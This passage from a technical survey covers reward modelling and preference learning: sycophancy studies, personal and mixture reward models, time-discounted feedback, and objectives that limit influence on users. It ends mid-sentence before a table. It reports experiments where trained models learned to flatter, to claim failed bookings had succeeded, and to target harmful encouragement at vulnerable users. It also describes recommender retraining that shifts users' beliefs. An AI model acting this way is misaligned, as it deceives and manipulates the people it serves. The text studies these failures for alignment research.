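In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot more often cited objective advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial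 Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked to a sycophantic model trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, liked a chatbot with extra sycophancy no more than the ordinary version, and if anything liked it less. The paper suggests that AI companies may already have tuned their models to the level of sycophancy users prefer. This finding is compatible with the results of Ibrahim and colleagues, who compared flattery with neutrality rather than with more flattery. If approval peaks somewhere between neutrality and extra sycophancy, a reward model that captured the peak would stop rewarding increases in flattery beyond it.

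### Influence on the people who give feedback

Flattery appeals to preferences that people already have. To show influence in the sense of Bob's example, a study has to show that the person's beliefs, feelings or preferences changed, and that the change affected their feedback.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found both in simulation. They took a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which were themselves language models. They used four settings:

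| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a failed booking | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Play down the harms so that more users take it |

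In the first two settings, the model told users what they wanted to hear. In the other two, it influenced what users believed or decided before they gave their rating. Users who couldn't see that the booking had failed believed it had worked. Users who were unsure about something harmful, such as trying a drug, decided to do it and then rated later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this last setting is unrealistic, because they assumed that the harmful choice turns out well for the user.

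In a version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background information suggested that they were gullible or dependent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat everyone else properly. A small mixture weight limits a group's influence only while the policy can't distinguish its members from other users. If the prompt identifies them, the policy can maximise their ratings without lowering anyone else's.

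The standard precaution of mixing in ordinary safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better overall. In the booking setting, it stopped the false claims of success, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter didn't detect. The trained models often did no worse than the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

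These experiments show that a policy can learn to manipulate people when feedback rewards it, but they don't measure how often real people's feedback rewards manipulation. They also covered only one or two replies at a time. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, training was too unstable to show a clear increase in harm, so the theorem about long horizons remains untested here.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related patterns in 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. These were conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

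In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for such effects received more thumbs-up than average. On artificial prompts, a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes preferred the riskier response. Training on either signal could therefore reinforce this behavior.

Most of this evidence concerns what a conversation might do to someone, since Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't see what happened next. But they could see that some users sent personal messages Claude had written for them, then came back and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Like Derek, these users later rejected the result of help they had asked for. A thumbs-up given when Claude wrote the message would have recorded only their first judgement.

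The clearest evidence that flattery changes people over time comes from a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. They randomly assigned 1,364 people either to no chatbot or to discuss personal matters every other day with an affirming, neutral or challenging one. People with the affirming chatbot still preferred to ask friends and family for advice rather than the AI, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

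Users of the affirming chatbot also felt increasingly understood over the weeks, and this feeling rose faster than in the neutral group. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it couldn't have been adapting to them over time. The users themselves had probably changed, and if they had been rating replies, their later ratings would have come from a different θ than their first ones.

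The effects were small, and only one response to the conversations, the feeling of being understood, grew over time. Ibrahim and colleagues set the chatbots' styles with written instructions, so their experiment shows that flattery can change users, but not that training on users' approval would lead a model to exploit this. Testing this directly would require repeatedly training a model on real people's feedback while tracking how those people changed. Williams and colleagues considered working with real users, but judged that it would be very costly and might be unethical in the settings they studied.

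## Reward models that keep people's judgements apart

A developer who wants to avoid training a policy on a score that mixes different people's judgements badly can change what the reward model outputs. The model can give each response a range of scores, or the developer can fit several reward functions, perhaps one for each person. The developer can also do without scores and train the policy directly on people's preferences between responses.

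### A range of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning along with their Borda theorem. It uses the same anonymous comparisons as an ordinary reward model, but the network outputs a distribution of scores for each response. In the simpler version, this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. If we draw one score for A and one for B at random, the chance that A's is higher is

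P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Training minimises −log of this probability for the recorded choices. A second, categorical version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

Anonymous comparisons contain some information about the spread. Suppose a weak rival has a mean of 0 and a strong rival has a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A response with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation beats the weak rival 92% of the time and the strong one 8% of the time. A more divisive response, with the same mean but a standard deviation of 3, beats the weak rival 74% of the time and the strong one 26% of the time. A response that loses to weak rivals and beats strong ones unusually often therefore gets a wide distribution.

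The method also gives a measure of hidden context for a whole dataset:

r² = variance of μ across responses / (variance of μ across responses + average of s²).

The r² value is the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. A low r² suggests that much of the variation comes from something the model doesn't observe.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's public data, where annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. It was only 0.53 on the two combined, so the method detected the mixture even though the model had no labels showing which comparisons were which.

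They then tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
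| One score, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical distribution, combined data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring each response by the bottom of its score distribution, rather than by a single score, roughly halved the preference for harmful answers. Harmful answers to these prompts are often helpful in a narrow sense, so their distributions are wide and their worst scores are low.

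This caution isn't always desirable. In the college example, most students were mildly annoyed by advice about the Pell Grant, but a minority needed it badly. That advice would also have a wide distribution of scores, and judging it by the low end of that distribution would push it down further. Because the data are anonymous, it's also impossible to tell from the width of the distribution whether judgements vary between people or within one person.

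Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out another problem that arises when an assistant makes several decisions in a row. Suppose it plans two dinners for Alice and her brother. The stew and the omelette are each worth 1 to Alice and 0 to him, while the burger is worth 0 to her and 1 to him. The scores for each dish have the same distribution, half 1 and half 0. But stew followed by omelette gives Alice 2 and her brother nothing, while omelette followed by burger gives them 1 each. To tell these plans apart, the developer needs to know which scores came from the same person.

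### Several reward functions

A mixture model keeps scores together by fitting several complete reward functions. In Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, the chance that someone prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Σ f_k(x) × σ(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B)),

where r_k is one of the reward functions and f_k(x) is its weight for prompt x. Training adjusts the functions and the weights together, with an extra term that discourages any one function from taking all the weight. Two functions are enough for the earlier example in which 60% of judgements rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. One function learns each ranking, and together they match all three percentages, which a single set of scores could not do.

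The developer then needs to know which function to use for a given request. Shen and colleagues trained a small network, called a router, on 50 examples for each criterion, with the criterion written into the prompt. After each recorded choice, a function's target weight is its old weight times a factor that increases with the probability the function assigned to that choice. In the simplest setting, this is Bayes' rule. If two functions start with equal weight and assign probabilities of 80% and 30% to the recorded choice, their new weights are 73% and 27%.

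The researchers used two datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, that judge responses by separate criteria such as correctness, clarity or humor. They turned the judgements into comparisons and mixed them together. The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred response:

| Training data | Test data | Single reward | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 78.3% |
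| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Large collection of about 700,000 comparisons | RPR | 80.0% | 81.1% |

The 16-point gain in the first row came from a training set of only 5,800 comparisons. When both methods learned from the large collection, the gain on the same test was about 1 point. The groups in this experiment were also criteria rather than people, so it doesn't show that the method can separate annotators. If the method were fitted to Alice's choices, its two functions might represent her rested and tired states.

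Mixture models can also learn preferences that a developer would not want to serve. Shen and colleagues suggest testing each reward function in the mixture on safety data and switching off any that favors harmful responses.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues search for a set of Pareto-optimal reward functions. A function is Pareto-optimal if no other function gets all the same comparisons right and at least one more. Their algorithm starts with random candidates and goes through the recorded comparisons in random order. At each comparison, it discards the candidates that get it wrong, unless all the remaining candidates do. The survivor goes into the next pool, and the algorithm repeats the selection with new shuffles until the pool is full. It then makes small random changes to the functions in the pool and starts again with them.

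Suppose Alice's data contain five choices: stew over omelette, omelette over stew, stew over burger, burger over stew, and omelette over burger. The candidates are her rested ranking (stew, omelette, burger), her tired ranking (omelette, burger, stew) and the ranking from the pooled fit (omelette, stew, burger). If "stew over omelette" comes first, only the rested ranking remains. Over all shuffles, the algorithm picks her rested and tired rankings 37.5% of the time each, and the pooled ranking 25% of the time.

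It therefore recovers both of her real rankings, plus one that she never holds. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues proved that the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal, but a Pareto-optimal policy is not necessarily the best for any group. Their theorem also assumes that the data contain no mistakes. If people contradict their own earlier answers as often as the retests suggest, some of the selected functions may fit mistakes rather than preferences.

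In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for an ensemble, a weighted set of reward functions, that reproduces the spread of opinion among annotators. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, functions with 70% of the weight should score A higher. Halpern and colleagues don't try to recover real groups of annotators, since anonymous comparisons can't identify them.

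A fairly small ensemble can come close. Suppose we could draw k annotators at random and use each one's own reward function with equal weight. For a pair on which a share p prefers A, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The same bound holds for the average over all pairs, so at least one ensemble of 25 functions has an average squared error of 0.01 or less, equivalent to a typical error of 10 percentage points. ∎

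In practice, nobody can observe those functions, and finding a perfect ensemble is computationally intractable even for one prompt. Halpern and colleagues instead approximate one by fitting the first function to the vote shares and each later function to the remaining error, then readjusting the weights. They tested this on four datasets, three with human annotators and one with scores from other models. Ensembles of two to four functions matched the votes better than any single function would if it always predicted the majority's choice with certainty. The gains levelled off at around six functions.

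An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 70/30 split as well as an ensemble of reward functions can, but the ensemble also lets a developer train a separate policy on each function. The developer can then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. A policy trained hard on the Bradley–Terry model's single score would give the majority's answer nearly every time.

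### A reward function for each person

If a developer knows who made each comparison, the reward model can take the person as an input. The main difficulty is that most people provide only a few comparisons. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, deal with this by sharing most of the model:

r_i(x, y) = v_i · g(x, y).

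Here g turns a response into a short list of features, and v_i is the list of weights that person i gives to them. The developer learns g from everyone's comparisons. When a new person arrives, the developer freezes g and fits only that person's weights. With five features, the developer has to estimate only five numbers from a few comparisons, instead of a whole network. If five numbers are still too many to estimate, the developer can group similar people and fit one set of weights per group.

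The mathematical guarantee requires the original annotators to be diverse enough to reveal every feature that matters. For example, if none of them cared how easily a screen reader can handle a response, g may have no feature for it, in which case no choice of weights could represent a blind user's preferences.

Personal reward functions don't settle decisions that affect everyone, such as which requests a public chatbot refuses, so Park and colleagues also study rules for combining them. The simplest rule is to average people's scores, but fitted scores depend on how consistently people choose. If Alice picks the stew over the burger 75% of the time, the gap between her fitted scores is 1.1 in favor of the stew. If her brother picks the burger 95% of the time, his gap is 2.9 in favor of the burger, so the burger has the higher average score. His larger gap may mean that he cares more, or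 just that he chooses more consistently.

People could also exaggerate to get their way. Park and colleagues design a system of charges that makes honest reporting each person's best strategy, but it relies on a specific model of what people want from the outcome and how they value money.

Another way to personalise is to infer a description of the user from past choices. Variational preference learning turns several of a user's labelled comparisons into a list of numbers, which the reward model receives along with the prompt and response. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, infer a description in words instead. A language model guesses why the user made each choice, keeps the explanations that best predict the user's other choices, and writes a short persona from them. The user can read this persona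 and object to it, which they couldn't do with a list of numbers.

Ryan and colleagues tested both methods on real users from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. These are the results with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters:

| Method | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge that knows nothing about the user | 52.8% | 53.7% |
| AI judge with the user's demographic details | 54.1% | – |
| AI judge with a persona and examples of past choices | 55.2% | 61.6% |
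| Variational preference learning | 58.2% | 54.9% |

Guessing would score 50%. The test was deliberately hard, since the researchers kept only pairs on which several AI judges disagreed. The Chatbot Arena figures are uncertain by 4 to 6 points because half of the users had made seven comparisons or fewer. Variational preference learning was trained on comparisons from the same dataset, while the judges were not, so its lead on PRISM isn't due only to personalisation.

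*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a personalised generative reward model. The model reads a user's past choices and any stated preferences, writes a persona and a marking scheme for the current request, and then scores the responses. It improved on earlier results on personalised benchmarks by an average of 2.31%. Averaging several marking schemes and using the preferences of similar users added another 3%.

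Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measures more directly what one kind of personalisation adds to a shared reward model. Raj fitted a model to PRISM's pooled comparisons, then gave each participant a slope and an offset:

predicted rating = slope × score + offset.

Each person has few ratings, so Raj moves their estimated offset towards the average. The weight on a person's own estimate is V/(V + E), where V is the variance between people and E is the variance of the estimation error. If V and E are equal, someone whose ratings suggest an offset 10 points above average gets one 5 points above average.

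The typical error in predicting a new rating fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale, or 8.6%. But the share of comparisons the model predicted correctly stayed at 68.3%. Stretching or shifting all of one person's scores doesn't change which response ranks higher, as long as the slope is positive. Most of the improvement also appeared when Raj shuffled the reward scores to remove any information about the responses, which means the method had mainly learned that some people give higher ratings than others.

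Even a real gain in accuracy may not produce a better policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measured the rank correlation between how accurately reward models predicted individual preferences on its benchmark and how well the resulting responses suited those individuals. The correlation was 0.26 when the reward model was used to pick the best of several responses and 0.37 when it was used to train a policy. These were the highest correlations among the benchmarks compared, but they are low enough that a developer relying on the benchmark could easily choose the wrong reward model.

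### What personal rewards require and what they risk

All these methods need a record that links a person's choices over time. Demographic details are a poor substitute. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained people's slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and the offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. A developer who wants to personalise has to keep a history of each user's judgements, and some users will reasonably object to that.

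Personalising reward models also removes a protection against flattery. Suppose 80% of people prefer a response that corrects a false belief, and the 20% who hold the belief prefer a response that confirms it. A pooled reward model scores the correction higher for everyone, but a personal reward model for one of the 20% would score the confirmation higher. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the policy had to recognise susceptible users from their conversations, but with personal rewards the training signal would identify them. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly because they worry that tailoring a model to each individual creates echo chambers.

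Separating judgements by person doesn't separate those the same person made at different times. A reward model fitted only to Alice's judgements would still mix those she made when rested with those she made when tired, and would still rank the omelette first. PRISM has the opposite problem, because each participant gave all their feedback in one sitting. A personal model trained on it may represent how someone felt during that sitting as a lasting preference.

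The model by Zhang, Lin and colleagues partly addresses this by writing a new persona for each request. Their example is a user who wants short answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual settings. This works only if the request or the user's history reveals the situation.

### What response times add

Retraining a reward model for each person, or each time someone's preferences change, is slow. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*) avoid retraining by giving a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, several of a new person's choices as part of its input. The transformer then predicts that person's next choice.

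They also include how long each choice took, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. They use a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up at a rate d, the difference between the two responses' scores, with random noise added. The person chooses when the total reaches +1/2 or −1/2. Code a choice of the first response as z = 1 and the second as z = −1, and write t for the time taken. The averages are then

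mean of z = tanh(d/2), and mean of t = tanh(d/2) / (2d).

Dividing the first by the second gives 2d, so

d = mean of z / (2 × mean of t).

The benefit is greatest for strong preferences:

| Difference in scores, d | Chance of choosing the better response | Average time (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.231 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.151 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.083 |

Between the last two rows, choices barely change, but the average time falls by 45%. A few timed choices could therefore distinguish a firm preference from an overwhelming one. Without the times, this would take hundreds of choices.

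Sun and colleagues proved that their simplest transformer can't adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited data. The theorem covers only one layer of a simplified kind of attention, though they describe the result as a fundamental limit of binary labels. That layer applies a fixed linear formula to the average of a person's choices. Choice probabilities flatten out as preferences get stronger, and a linear formula can't undo that curve for everyone. Another method could undo it by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula.

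The evidence from real people comes from 42 participants who chose between pairs of foods. Each option contained two foods, and the participant would receive one of them at random. Sun and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, on most of the participants and tested it on the others:

| Choices shown from the new group | Without response times | With response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
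| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

A gain of 7 points from information that a website could easily record is promising. But the model's inputs also included each participant's earlier ratings of the foods, and no developer has such ratings for chatbot responses. The theory also relies on averaging over many people with identical preferences who answer the same question.

Comparing chatbot responses also differs from choosing food because much of the time goes into reading. An annotator may take longer because a response is long or because they are tired, and the formula would treat both as signs of a weak preference. Workers paid by the task have a reason to hurry, which would make their preferences look strong. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably.

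### Learning without a score

All the methods so far rank responses by a score at some stage. When majority preferences form a cycle, any single ranking has to contradict at least one majority. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by training a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. The policy then plays a game against other possible policies. Each produces a response, and the one whose response people prefer wins. As Halpern and colleagues describe in their survey, the method looks for the policy with the best worst-case chance of winning:

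π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all policies π′, of P(π preferred to π′).

In practice, developers approach this by training the policy against versions of itself.

Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A response's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative, which is 0.55 for B and 0.475 for both A and C. A reward model therefore ranks B first, and a policy trained strongly to maximize that reward produces B nearly every time. But 55% of people would prefer a policy that always gave A. That policy would lose to one that always gave C, which would in turn lose to the policy that gives B.

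The solution is to mix the responses. Write each majority's margin as its share minus the opposing share: 0.1 for A over B, 0.3 for B over C, and 0.2 for C over A. In a cycle of three, the best probability for each response is proportional to the margin between the other two. This gives A 3/6, B 2/6 and C 1/6. Counting identical responses as ties, the policy's chance of winning against each fixed response is:

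- Against A: 3/6 × 50% + 2/6 × 45% + 1/6 × 60% = 50%.
- Against B: 3/6 × 55% + 2/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 35% = 50%.
- Against C: 3/6 × 40% + 2/6 × 65% + 1/6 × 50% = 50%.

No policy can do better than break even against it, since every policy is some mixture of A, B and C. Social choice theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change it, although adding near-copies can. The mixture also has the lowest possible worst-case loss of average utility, as the distortion bounds showed.

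However, the mixture doesn't match responses to people, so half of all users get A whether or not they like it. If one response beats every other by a majority, the policy gives only that response, no matter how large a minority ranks it last.

Like a reward model, the preference model mixes judgements from different people and states. Alice prefers the stew to each of the other dishes in 60% of her judgements, so Nash learning recommends it every night, including the nights when she would rank it last.

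## Reward models and objectives that take time into account

The usual loss gives a comparison the same weight whether it is a day old or a year old. Fitting several reward functions doesn't fully solve this because, as Sun and colleagues point out, the developer has to specify the set in advance, and people may later develop preferences that none of the functions covers. A developer who has recorded when each comparison was made can instead give recent comparisons more weight.

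### Giving old comparisons less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from a Bradley–Terry model whose scores can change with the date t:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t)).

They don't assume any particular pattern of change, and they estimate only the current scores. To do so, they fit one set of scores to all the data and discount each comparison by its age:

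loss = −Σ γ^age × log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

A comparison's age is the number of periods between it and the newest data, and the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the discounted loss becomes the ordinary loss. Son and colleagues use the discounted loss to train a policy through direct preference optimization, but the same discount works for training a separate reward model.

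With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses 5% of its weight each period and half of it in about 13.5 periods. The weights 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so even an endless history has only as much total weight as 20 new periods, and the latest 20 periods supply 64% of that total. The discounted average has the same random error as an ordinary average over (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) = 39 periods. This is more than 20 because the older comparisons still add some information.

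The best discount depends on how much preferences have changed. Suppose a developer collects two comparisons of A and B every week for 100 weeks. People choose A 30% of the time for the first 80 weeks and 70% of the time for the last 20. The table shows how well different discounts estimate the current 70%. The typical error combines the bias from old data with the random error from limited data.

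| Discount per week | Equivalent number of comparisons | Average estimate | Typical error | Typical error if preferences had never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 200 | 38% | 32 points | 3 points |
| 0.95 | 77 | 56% | 15 points | 5 points |
| 0.9 | 38 | 65% | 9 points | 7 points |
| 0.8 | 18 | 70% | 11 points | 11 points |
| 0.5 | 6 | 70% | 19 points | 19 points |

Without a discount, the estimate is precise but mostly describes a preference that people no longer have. A discount of 0.5 makes it describe their current preference, but the estimate is then based on the equivalent of only six comparisons. A discount of 0.9 works best here, though if preferences had not changed, it would more than double the error compared with no discount.

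Son and colleagues derive a choice of discount for a simplified policy:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T)),

where T is the number of periods, d is the number of parameters and B is a limit on the total distance the true parameters move. In one of their simulations, eight parameters move a distance of about 3.1 over 100 periods, which gives a discount of about 0.94. The difficulty is that a developer has to know B beforehand, and B measures how much preferences have changed. Learning is also slower than it would be with fixed preferences. For a given amount of drift, halving their bound on the lost reward takes 16 times as many comparisons, while standard methods with fixed preferences need 4 times as many.

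Experiments with the method used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, opinions on global issues moved gradually over 100 periods from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Models trained with a discount of 0.95 predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. Adding the period number to the prompt barely helped ordinary training.

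In another experiment, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model's preferences to another's. When the switch came after 80 of the 100 periods, the outdated labels had 80% of the weight in ordinary training and 35% with the discount. In the tests of sudden changes, the gap in accuracy between the two methods reached 20 points when the switch was recent and most labels had flipped. The two methods did about equally well when little or nothing had changed.

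The test conditions favored discounting. Son and colleagues simulated all the drift, and on one dataset they set the discount using the true date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't know. As a result, a label from just before the switch counted less than 1% as much as a new one.

Discounting also can't distinguish people changing their minds from a change in the workforce. The move from American to German opinions is a change in who answers, but the loss treats it the same way as Americans adopting German views. A developer whose vendor replaced its annotators last month would therefore give the new annotators' labels extra weight.

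Passing states cause a similar problem. Suppose Alice prefers the stew on Sunday and the burger on Friday, and the discount is 0.95 per day. By Friday, her Sunday judgement is five days old and counts 0.77 times as much as her Friday one, so the fit predicts that she prefers the burger 56% of the time. If the developer had asked her on Friday first and then on Sunday, two days later, the fit would predict that she prefers the stew 53% of the time.

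Son and colleagues compare their method to privileged reward, because it treats present preferences as the ones that matter, and to initial reward, because the trained model stays fixed while people use it. Discounting older feedback gives the model a more recent starting point, but it still becomes outdated as preferences change after training, like any other fixed model.

### Forgetting only what has changed

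A user who starts to want longer answers probably still wants them to be accurate. A uniform discount makes the system forget both preferences at the same rate, so it has to relearn the preference for accuracy, which never changed. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) try to make the system forget only outdated preferences.

The system chooses one of several responses to show a user and receives a rating only for that one. A small reward model predicts the ratings from features of the user and the response, and tracks how much evidence it has about each combination of features. When there is little evidence, the system is more likely to try a response to see how the user reacts. In the standard version of this method, evidence only accumulates, so once the system has enough evidence of a preference, it is unlikely to test it again, even if the user has changed.

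PEARL can reduce that confidence. If its prediction error is larger than the user's recent average, it adds uncertainty about the features of that response, in proportion to the square of the error. Suppose the system has learned that a user likes short, formal answers, and the user starts to prefer long ones. The unexpected ratings make it less certain about length but leave most of its confidence about formality intact. It also experiments more with that user until its predictions improve.

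Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy simulated changes in the preferences of PRISM participants. With moderate drift, PEARL scored 4 points higher than a baseline that always picks the response with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything uniformly. When preferences stayed stable, PEARL did about as well as that baseline. A model that stopped learning before the change did worse than choosing responses at random.

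A large error can also come from noise. PRISM participants sometimes gave very different ratings to identical responses, and PEARL would treat some of these as signs of change. It added uncertainty after about 40% of interactions, so it probably reacted to much ordinary variation. This may do little harm if the system only tries a few extra responses, but the trigger isn't evidence that a person has changed.

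A system also has to keep offering alternatives in order to detect a change in a user's preferences. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarises product reviews according to what each user cares about. When a simulated user's interest moved gradually from one aspect of a product to another, the system's estimates lagged because it received feedback only after each summary. The version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better than one that used a fixed selection rule.

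*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) takes the more direct approach of asking the user. It gives an assistant a written memory of each user's preferences. The assistant asks a question when the memory doesn't make clear what to do, and updates the memory when the user corrects it. In the paper's example, the assistant learns that Kate likes Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy. She says she prefers tea when sleepy, so the assistant stores that too. When it later brings her tea, it learns that she now prefers coffee.

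Liang and colleagues proved that asking questions before acting isn't enough when preferences change. An assistant that is confident but wrong has no reason to ask, so without corrections afterward, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If every correction reveals the right action and the assistant updates immediately, it makes about one mistake per change in preferences.

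The assistant can learn from Kate's phrase "when I am sleepy", but not from a comparison, that her preference depends on her state and that Coke is still right at other times. However, in the proof, an action is a mistake whenever it isn't what the user wants at that moment. This assumes that the user's current state should decide what the assistant does, and an assistant built this way would help Alice order the burger she had asked it to refuse.

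### Periodic retraining

A developer can also follow changing preferences by collecting new feedback and refitting the reward model. The new model incorporates every change since the last round, including changes the system caused. Discounting older feedback speeds this up. If a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and he keeps giving feedback at the same rate, a weekly discount factor of 0.95 makes his new judgements outweigh all his earlier ones after 14 weeks. Once his new beliefs are fixed, asking him again does not protect against this.

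Retraining can also give a system a longer horizon than its designers intended. Carroll and colleagues show this for recommender systems that choose one item at a time by predicting a long-term measure, such as how long the user will keep watching. YouTube used session watch time in this way in 2016.

For example, suppose the system in Bob's case picks each item by its predicted total reward over the rest of a three-item session. At first it shows no conspiracy theories, except in a few random tests.

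1. In the first round, a test on someone with Bob's original views earns −100 and nothing afterwards. A test on someone who already believes the theories earns +100. After retraining, the system shows them to believers only.
2. In the second round, a test at the start of Bob's session again earns −100, but it turns him into a believer. The system then shows him two more, which earn +100 each. The total is +100, while doing nothing earns 0.
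3. After the next retraining, the system therefore starts Bob's sessions with a conspiracy theory.

The system chooses only the next item each time, but its predictions now include what it will do later. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole period the measure covers. Real platforms may not reach that policy because their predictions are imperfect, their users change for other reasons, and they often filter or rearrange recommendations.

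### Objectives that limit influence

No estimation method can determine which of the preferences a person has held at different times should count. Keswani and colleagues list some possible answers for when someone's moral judgement has changed: the earlier preference, the later one, their average, or neither. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system that acts over time. Real-time, final, initial and privileged reward can all favor changing a person in ways the person would once have rejected. The other four were designed, in different ways, to limit this.

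**Natural shifts reward** judges each step by the states the person would probably have been in without the AI system:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1).

People change even without AI, so this objective doesn't hold them to their first preferences. But it ignores any improvement the system makes possible. Suppose Alice would be tired on 70% of Friday evenings without her assistant. By her earlier scores, Friday's stew is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the burger 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If the assistant helps her sleep better and she is rested every Friday, the objective still favors the burger, which she no longer wants.

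This objective can also favor harmful influence. Without the system, Derek would keep wanting to be a poet, so the objective favors making him one even though he would then hate it. A developer also has to estimate what would have happened to each user without the system. Researchers who study social media have used several baselines, including a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all, and they disagree about which is appropriate.

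**Constrained real-time reward** scores each step by the person's actual state but forbids any influence on those states:

maximise Σ_t R_θ_t(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), subject to P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | π) = P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | inaction).

If the system can't change the person, it can't earn a higher score by making them easier to please. It could still serve Alice stew on Sunday and a burger on Friday, provided that dinner doesn't affect her state. But the constraint also rules out good influence, such as helping someone sleep better. Because θ includes beliefs, a strict reading would even forbid an assistant from telling someone a fact they wouldn't otherwise have learned. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy the constraint allows is to do nothing.

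**Myopic reward** counts only the next step, R_θ_t(s_t, a_t, s_t+1). A system that maximizes it has no incentive to change someone for the sake of later reward, but it still selects clickbait and can't pursue benefits that take longer than one step. Repeated retraining may also bring that incentive back if the one-step score is a prediction about many steps.

The fourth objective, **ParetoUD**, allows influence when every state accepts the result. It first keeps the policies that satisfy

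EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward judged from state θ. Carroll and colleagues call this condition unambiguous desirability. Among the remaining policies, the system chooses one that is Pareto-efficient, which means that no other would be better from one state without being worse from another.

The table shows what each objective recommends in four of their examples, when Bob starts with his original views and Diana starts out tired:

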